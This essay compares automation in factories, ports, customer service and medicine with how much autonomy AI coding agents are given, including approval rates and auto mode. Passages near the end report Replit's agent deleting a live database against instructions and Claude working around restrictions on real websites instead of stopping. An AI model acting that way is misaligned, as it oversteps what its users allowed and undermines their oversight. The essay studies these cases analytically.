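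Tesla later bought that factory and repeated GM's mistake there. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, but produced only 2,425 in the last three months of that year. One robot was supposed to place fibreglass mats on battery packs, but it kept failing to pick up the mats. Engineers found that the cars didn't need them. Tesla tore out a complicated network of conveyor belts, added a more manual assembly line in a tent, and reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June 2018. Elon Musk had written that April that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his.

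Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein had worked out that Tesla's plan made little sense even if the robots worked. They estimated that automating final assembly might save $150 of labour a car. The equipment would cost about $4,000 more for each car of annual capacity, or about $570 a car over seven years, which is almost four times the saving.

Final assembly costs so much to automate because the parts vary. A robot can weld the same spot on a steel panel repeatedly, but a bundle of wires hangs a little differently each time, and a worker can feel whether a clip has snapped into place. Automakers had automated most welding and painting long before Tesla's attempt. Each remaining step needed a special machine that saved only a few minutes of labour. Computer vision is similar, in that the last few points of accuracy are the most expensive.

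Long chains of machines also break down often. Suppose a line has 50 automatic stations, each working 99% of the time. If a fault at any station stops the whole line, the line runs only 0.99^50 of the time, or about 61%. A firm can keep stores of half-finished parts between stations so that one fault doesn't stop the rest, but these take up space and cost money. Workers prevent some of these stoppages at no extra cost when they straighten a bent part or work around a jammed feeder.

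GM and Tesla reversed only part of their automation and still use many robots. They brought people back because too much automation had made them less competitive, and no law or union forced them to. But both reversals depended on the machines being unable to adapt. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics credits AI and machine vision with making robots more capable, and expects easier programming to lower the cost of installing them. If robots learn to handle a loose bundle of wires, automating that kind of work could become profitable.

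### Factories that run in the dark

A few factories are automated enough to run without lights. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has used robots to build other robots at a site near Mount Fuji since 2001, and they can work unsupervised for up to 30 days. In 2024 the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a factory in Beijing that it says can run around the clock and make ten million phones a year, with its key processes fully automated.

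Xiaomi's factory cost 2.4 billion yuan, or about $33 for each phone of annual capacity. Spread over five years of production, that is less than $7 a phone. The investment makes financial sense because the company makes a huge number of small, nearly identical objects, and its designers can change a phone to suit the machines.

People at such factories still maintain the equipment, investigate defects, bring in supplies and prepare the lines for new models. Many smaller workshops are unstaffed only at night, when machines cut the metal that the day shift loaded. The people in these factories are out of the loop for each phone or part, but production would soon stop without them.

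Unstaffed factories are also unusual. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the federation's figures for 2025:

| Country | Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| United States | 323 |
| China | 193 |
| World | 152 |

Even South Korea has about nine manufacturing employees for each robot, and the worldwide figure is 66. China's robot density has risen by 147% since 2020, and the country accounted for 59% of the robots installed in 2025.

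These figures show roughly how much firms automate, but they are a poor guide to autonomy because a robot that stops for a person's approval counts the same as one that works alone. Density also rises if a factory dismisses workers without buying any robots. The figures can also change sharply between years. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* puts South Korea's figure for 2024 at 1,220. Korean factories installed another 30,000 robots in 2025, so the apparent fall from that figure probably reflects revised data.

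### Container ports

At a container terminal, cranes lift boxes off a ship, vehicles carry them to a yard, and other cranes stack them until a lorry, train or another ship collects them. Rotterdam began automating some of this work in the early 1990s, so other ports have had three decades to copy it.

In 2021, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found some automation at only 53 port terminals, with about 4% of world capacity, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). Automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. They saved on wages but paid more for equipment, so whether they saved money overall depended largely on local pay and how many workers the machines replaced.

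*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found similarly mixed views among 34 port authorities, terminal operators, unions and other organisations. Most thought automation could increase capacity, for example by letting cranes stack containers closer together. But two operators reported that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Rain and fog can block a camera's view, and people still have to handle unexpected problems. GAO relied on interviews because it found too little research to draw broad conclusions.

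A few American ports and operators told GAO that automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be nearly worn out. The payback time depends heavily on cargo volume. If the equipment costs an extra $300 million and saves a busy terminal $20 million a year, it pays for itself in 15 years. A terminal with half the cargo might save only $10 million a year, and the equipment would wear out long before the 30 years needed to recover the money.

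The two reviews differ on ports that mainly move containers from one ship to another. The Forum thought these ports needed flexible human labour because their traffic rises and falls sharply. GAO heard that they were easier to automate because they handle fewer lorries and trains, which Singapore gave as a key reason for automating. Both effects may be real, and the best candidate for automation would then be a port with steady ship-to-ship traffic.

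Automation has spread since the Forum's report. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* counts 77 automated terminals in 2025, still less than 10% of all main terminals. Fully automated terminals have been the fastest-growing group since 2021, while growth in semi-automated ones has slowed. Steady pressure toward autonomy would look like this in its early stages, but adoption could also follow this path and then level off if the technology suits only a tenth of terminals.

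Even the most advanced terminals need people. Kuehne+Nagel's *‘Robots don’t pay taxes’* describes one in Rotterdam where remote operators control the first part of the crane's lift, workers on the ship handle the locks that hold containers together, and the rest of the container's journey is automatic. In Marketplace's *A Dutch port demonstrates how automation in the industry could work*, a union official says that 600 people work at a Rotterdam terminal that the press calls fully automated.

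### The dockworkers' contract

A contract between the employers' alliance USMX and the International Longshoremen's Association limits automation at ports on the American East and Gulf Coasts until September 2030. The *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships.

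Employers may add remotely operated cranes in the yard, but a union member must control the movement of the cargo. Each crane needs at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time. An employer that wants other new technology must negotiate staffing with the union, and if they can't agree, an arbitrator decides. A terminal that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day.

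The contract also increases the incentive to automate by raising the top basic wage from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029. Suppose software would let one person safely run four yard cranes for 4,000 hours a year. At $63 an hour, four operators cost about $1 million and one costs $252,000, so the staffing rule, which requires all four, would cost the terminal about $756,000 a year.

West Coast employers have much more freedom. The Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents them, quotes a contract that forbids the union from interfering with labour-saving devices. The Long Beach Container Terminal uses driverless vehicles and cranes, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Yet GAO found automated cargo equipment at only four of the ten largest American ports, and most West Coast terminals still rely on people to move containers.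 The union's resistance to automation in other ways may also explain this, but the limited automation suggests that cost would keep many terminals from automating even without a ban.

### Why job counts mislead

West Coast port employers and the dockworkers' union disagree about how automation affected jobs. A report by Nacht and Henry (2022), published by the employers' association, found that dock work at Los Angeles and Long Beach grew after terminals there automated. A study commissioned by the union found that automation had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. Both findings could be right, because the ports also handled more cargo. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that changes in trade can outweigh automation's effect on jobs.

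Bessen found the same pattern in weaving. Over the 19th century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, so production would have had to rise fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers at work. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more, and the United States had about four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830. In the 20th century, demand grew more slowly than productivity, and the jobs disappeared.

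Cash machines had a similar effect on bank tellers. Between 1988 and 2004, the average American city branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of city branches by 43%. The number of city tellers therefore fell by only about 7%. Nationwide, the number of tellers fell from more than 550,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, as customers moved to online banking and banks closed branches.

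Cash machines have always been fully autonomous at paying out money, but someone who counted only tellers in 2004 would have concluded that little had changed. Bessen's finding about the 1950 census has the same limitation, because an occupation still counts as surviving if machines take over most of its tasks and only a few people remain.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to matter most:

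| Case | Environment | Variation | Labour saved | Who could block it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Closed | Low | All operators | Nobody for long | Completed |
| New metro lines | Closed | Low | All drivers | Few people, as no drivers work there yet | Driverless in many cities |
| Victoria line | Closed | Low | One driver per train | Drivers' unions | Partial since 1968 |
| Iron ore trucks | Closed | Low | Several well-paid drivers per truck | Few people | Driverless and spreading |
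| Final assembly of cars | Closed | High | A few minutes per step | Unions at some firms | People do most of it |
| Container terminals | Mostly closed | Medium | Depends on local wages | Dockworkers' unions | Mixed |

A closed environment helps automation but isn't enough, since a car factory is as closed as a mine. The amount of variation better explains the difference between them. High wages encourage automation only if the machine removes whole jobs. A driverless truck saves four salaries, but a robot that fits one clip saves little because the worker beside it still has nearly as much to do.

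Carmakers have kept people in final assembly for the 40 years since GM's experiment, in a fiercely competitive industry and with no law that requires it. This is weaker evidence than it looks that partial automation is a stable equilibrium, because no large carmaker has shown that it can automate the whole job at a tolerable cost, so the technology may not be good enough. Ports are better evidence, because Rotterdam proved decades ago that automated yards work, yet most terminals elsewhere have found them a poor investment.

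The power to block automation matters most when it covers all competitors. The dockworkers' contract applies at ports from Maine to Texas, so a terminal in Savannah can't undercut one in New York by removing its crane operators. This solves the problem Birch faced when Alder dropped its clerks. But cargo can still move through the West Coast, Canada or Mexico, and employers can try to remove the limits on automation when the contract expires in 2030.

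## How much autonomy AI agents are given in practice

A firm can let an AI agent act without approval by changing a setting, and can change it back the same afternoon, whereas a port that automates its cranes may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a system it must keep for decades. How people use agents should therefore quickly show how much autonomy they want to give them. The main difficulty is that most of the public data comes from Anthropic, which sells agents and benefits when customers trust them.

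### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources of data. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, from customers who build on Anthropic's models. They couldn't link these calls into sessions. Privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

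In a typical run, Claude Code worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. This hardly changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They got somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to ordinary work.

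The increase was smooth, even when Anthropic released a better model. The researchers infer that users' trust and ambition were growing too, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. However, one run in a thousand reflects only the most ambitious uses. Running time is also a crude measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner without having any less autonomy.

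People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users.

If users switched from approving actions to watching the agent, that would explain both changes, because interrupting is the main way to correct an agent once approvals are off. But experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and stopping the agent once in 11 runs doesn't show that they watched the other ten. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the difference may come from users discovering that they can change this. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

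Among the tool calls from Anthropic's customers, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. This is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where approving each step is less practical. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

The study covers only Anthropic's customers, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic also couldn't see whether a customer's staff checked the work later, or whether the financial trades that some agents ordered were real. The company advises governments not to require approval of every action, since this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its data gives some support to that advice, but it also has a commercial interest in the policy.

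### A machine takes over the approvals

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since the agent may rarely ask to do anything foolish. And when Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

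An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI system instead of the user reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

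In this experiment, adding human approval to the AI check would have helped very little, because people caught only six commands that auto mode missed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If real users are as inattentive as these testers, approving every command takes a lot of time for very little safety.

The testers had less to lose than real users, though, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant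 requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions with all permission requests switched off when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The agent goes back to asking a person for approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

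Companies can let AI agents run commands without approving each one and still review the result. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, with no engineer approving individual commands. Its engineers review the finished code changes in the morning, before they enter the company's software.

### Handing over or working together

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes automated use, where a person hands Claude a task with little further input, from collaborative use, where the person and Claude work back and forth. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) classified 77% of business use through its programming interface as automated, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. That November, 52% of conversations in the app were collaborative and 45% were automated, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic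 Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the collaborative share was 53% by February 2026.

So ordinary conversations showed no steady move toward delegation over those months. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task. It also reported a sharp fall in automated use through the programming interface, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified, so the fall may not mean that businesses delegated less. Much of this traffic had come to be from Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests.

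In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) gave no new overall split but rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the other apps, mostly because people delegated more in Claude Code even when they wanted the same kind of output. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app but a single human instruction in Claude Code. A gap remained when both used the same model. This suggests that a product's design partly determines how autonomous it is, though people who want to delegate may also choose Claude Code for that reason.

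Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. On average, the agent took about ten actions per instruction. Users who knew the subject well got more work out of each instruction than novices did, so people who delegate more don't always understand the work less.

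The sample leaves out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People probably make the fewest decisions in those sessions. The 70% figure therefore describes how people share work with an agent while they are using it, and it could stay the same while more work moves to agents that run alone.

### When the agents wait for people

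Anthropic uses agents for nearly everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee in August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

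Gwern predicted that this delay would push people out. If waiting takes up 80% of a session, an agent that never waited would finish in a fifth of the time, while making the agent twice as fast would shorten the session by only 10%. Employees also can't read everything the agents write. Reading it all would take even non-technical staff about half the working week.

But an idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, and the person it is waiting for may be busy with another agent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The 80% figure therefore overstates what Anthropic would gain by removing people.

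So far, the company's staff have shifted toward managing agents, which rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that controlling AI would become a larger part of people's jobs. But junior hires fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires. If other firms do the same, fewer people will learn the work well enough to supervise it, as Catalini and colleagues fear.

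Anthropic is not a typical employer, but its *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports a milder version of the same pattern: few layoffs but less hiring. Because all of the companies are Anthropic's customers, the interviews can't show what happened at firms that tried agents and gave them up.

### Firms that want a person to approve changes

Two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat suggest that companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026 (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). VentureBeat asked respondents whether their organisations let agents change live software based on automated tests alone. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share that allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share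 that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. In a random sample of 118, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points. The article doesn't give July's sample size, but if it was similar, chance would be unlikely to explain a fall of 19 points. A larger problem is that the two surveys had separate groups of respondents, made up of readers and panel members who chose to take part. August's group included more people with the final say on buying AI, although the fall was larger among those buyers, from 88% to 61%.

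A month is also a short time for so many firms to change their policies. The 56% combines the 32% of firms that already allowed unreviewed changes with the 24% that were working toward allowing them. Plans are much easier to drop than working systems, and if the fall was mostly in plans, firms may have postponed giving agents more autonomy without taking back any they had already given.

They had reason to hesitate, since 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before releasing it had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Plumb's respondents also most often named human review (30%) as the reliability investment that would grow most, narrowly ahead of tools for monitoring live software.

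Other evidence suggests that firms use agents widely but keep people in charge of them. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, another survey by the vendor, found that 86% of organisations used coding agents for production software, but only 42% trusted agents to lead development work, even with human oversight.

The right amount of autonomy also varies between firms. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation. One software architect who works on driver assistance aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. A practitioner at a software services firm treats AI as "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant checking. Two of the researchers had earlier ranked companies on a five-level scale, but the team now rejects the idea that every organisation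 should move up it. In their view, a firm should give AI only as much authority as its tests, safeguards and staff can support. This suggests that firms will stop at different levels, but better tests and safeguards would justify more autonomy at many of them.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Some of the clearest reversals have been in customer service. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible shifts so that customers could always reach a human.

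Klarna kept its AI assistant after bringing people back. By November 2025 it reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, 22% more than at the start, and had saved the company $60 million. These are Klarna's own figures, and the company had used its success with AI to impress investors. Still, Klarna seems to have brought people back for the customers whom software served badly and left routine questions to the software. That looks like partial automation, but two years is too short to tell whether the human role will last.

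Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system for customer calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and managers had to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. It had misjudged how much work the system would remove, so the case shows that the technology wasn't ready but gives little evidence about what the bank would do with a better system.

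### What firms do after an agent causes trouble

Incidents can reduce demand for autonomy by showing firms that mistakes are more frequent or more expensive than they thought. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. Replit then separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent could plan without acting.

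Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude, acting as an agent, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

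Both companies reacted mainly by limiting what an agent could reach, rather than by having a person approve every action. Financial regulators responded to trading failures in the same way. About two weeks after publishing its account, Anthropic announced it would extend auto mode to most of its apps. The incidents evidently didn't convince the company that more human approvals were needed, although its customers may disagree. VentureBeat's August survey came too early to show how customers reacted.

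### How easily people can undo a mistake

The kinds of work where agents have most autonomy tend to be those where people can find and reverse mistakes cheaply:

| Work | How a mistake comes to light | How easily people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Often within minutes, through tests | Usually easily, by restoring the old version |
| Customer service | When a customer complains, if she does | Often, with a correction or refund |
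| Payments | On a statement, perhaps weeks later | Card payments can often be disputed, while some transfers are final |
| Medicine | Sometimes only after years | Sometimes not at all |

Coding therefore makes the case for autonomy look stronger than it is. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work may take much more effort. Even in coding, an agent can make mistakes that can't be undone, such as publishing a secret or deleting the only copy of some data.

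In customer service, a company may never learn about a mistake. A customer who gets a wrong answer may buy elsewhere without complaining, and the log will contain a short conversation that appears successful. Klarna measured savings from its assistant within weeks but took more than a year to act on the loss of quality.

Payments have been partly autonomous for decades. When a shopper taps a card, the bank's software approves or refuses the payment within seconds, without human review. With an AI agent, software also decides what to buy. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the number of servers offering agents tools for financial transactions had grown from 47 to more than 1,500. The count indicates how many developers expect agents to handle money, but it doesn't measure how much owners let them spend without approval.

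### Medical AI that decides without a clinician

American regulators approved an autonomous diagnostic system in 2018, even though medicine seems the field least suited to full autonomy. LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Based on its result, a primary care clinic either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tests again in a year, and no specialist has to interpret the photographs. In a trial of 900 patients, the system detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in about 90% of the others.

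The system makes many mistakes by the standards of aviation, but in this task most of them do fairly little harm. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment with a specialist. If the system misses the disease, the patient should be tested again a year later, and the disease usually develops slowly. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, so without the AI they might not be examined at all. The maker accepts liability for the system's diagnoses, which gives it a reason to make them accurate.

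Permission to act alone didn't bring rapid adoption. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 American insurance claims for this kind of test between 2018 and mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. A clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and see enough patients to recover the cost.

ChestLink, software that gained European approval in 2022, reports on chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal, and sends the rest to radiologists. If the software improves, its makers could lower the confidence threshold and let it report on a larger share of X-rays without changing anything else.

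In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The trial covers about 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed to the patient, and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software can renew drugs in that class on its own. If all 250 were correct, we could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. That may be enough if the errors are harmless delays or unnecessary renewals, but reviewing 250 renewals would probably not reveal a fatal mistake that happens once in 10,000.

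Each of the three systems acts alone only on a narrow decision. Doctors still handle nearly all the surrounding work, and the law usually requires them to. Their continued presence is therefore weak evidence of whether hospitals would keep them if cost were the only consideration.

### What a few years of use can establish

Approval of every command was not a stable equilibrium for coding, by the test from the start of this inquiry. No general law requires programmers to approve each command, and most users could switch on an alternative. Approving every command was Claude Code's default from its release in early 2025 until August 2026, but many users abandoned it before then.

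The same test doesn't yet work for the people who choose what to build and who review the finished code. Agents still make enough mistakes in this work for human judgment to be useful, so under either view, people would stay for now. A temporary decline in plans to allow unreviewed changes also fits both views, because firms may have found the level of autonomy that suits them or may be waiting for better models.

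A few years of data also can't show how often autonomous agents cause rare disasters. If such a disaster happened once in ten million actions, Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls would probably contain none. One expensive failure could change what insurers and regulators demand, and the years of minor mistakes before it would have given little warning.

Researchers could get more decisive data by following the same firms for many years and recording separately who approves commands, plans and finished work. The rejection rate for plans would be especially useful. Users now reject 39% of plans, so they have a good reason to keep reading them. If better models brought that rate down to 3%, the current rate for commands, steady market pressure should lead people to stop approving plans too. If they kept approving plans for another decade, even though no rule required it and their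 rivals had stopped, that would be strong evidence for a lasting human role.
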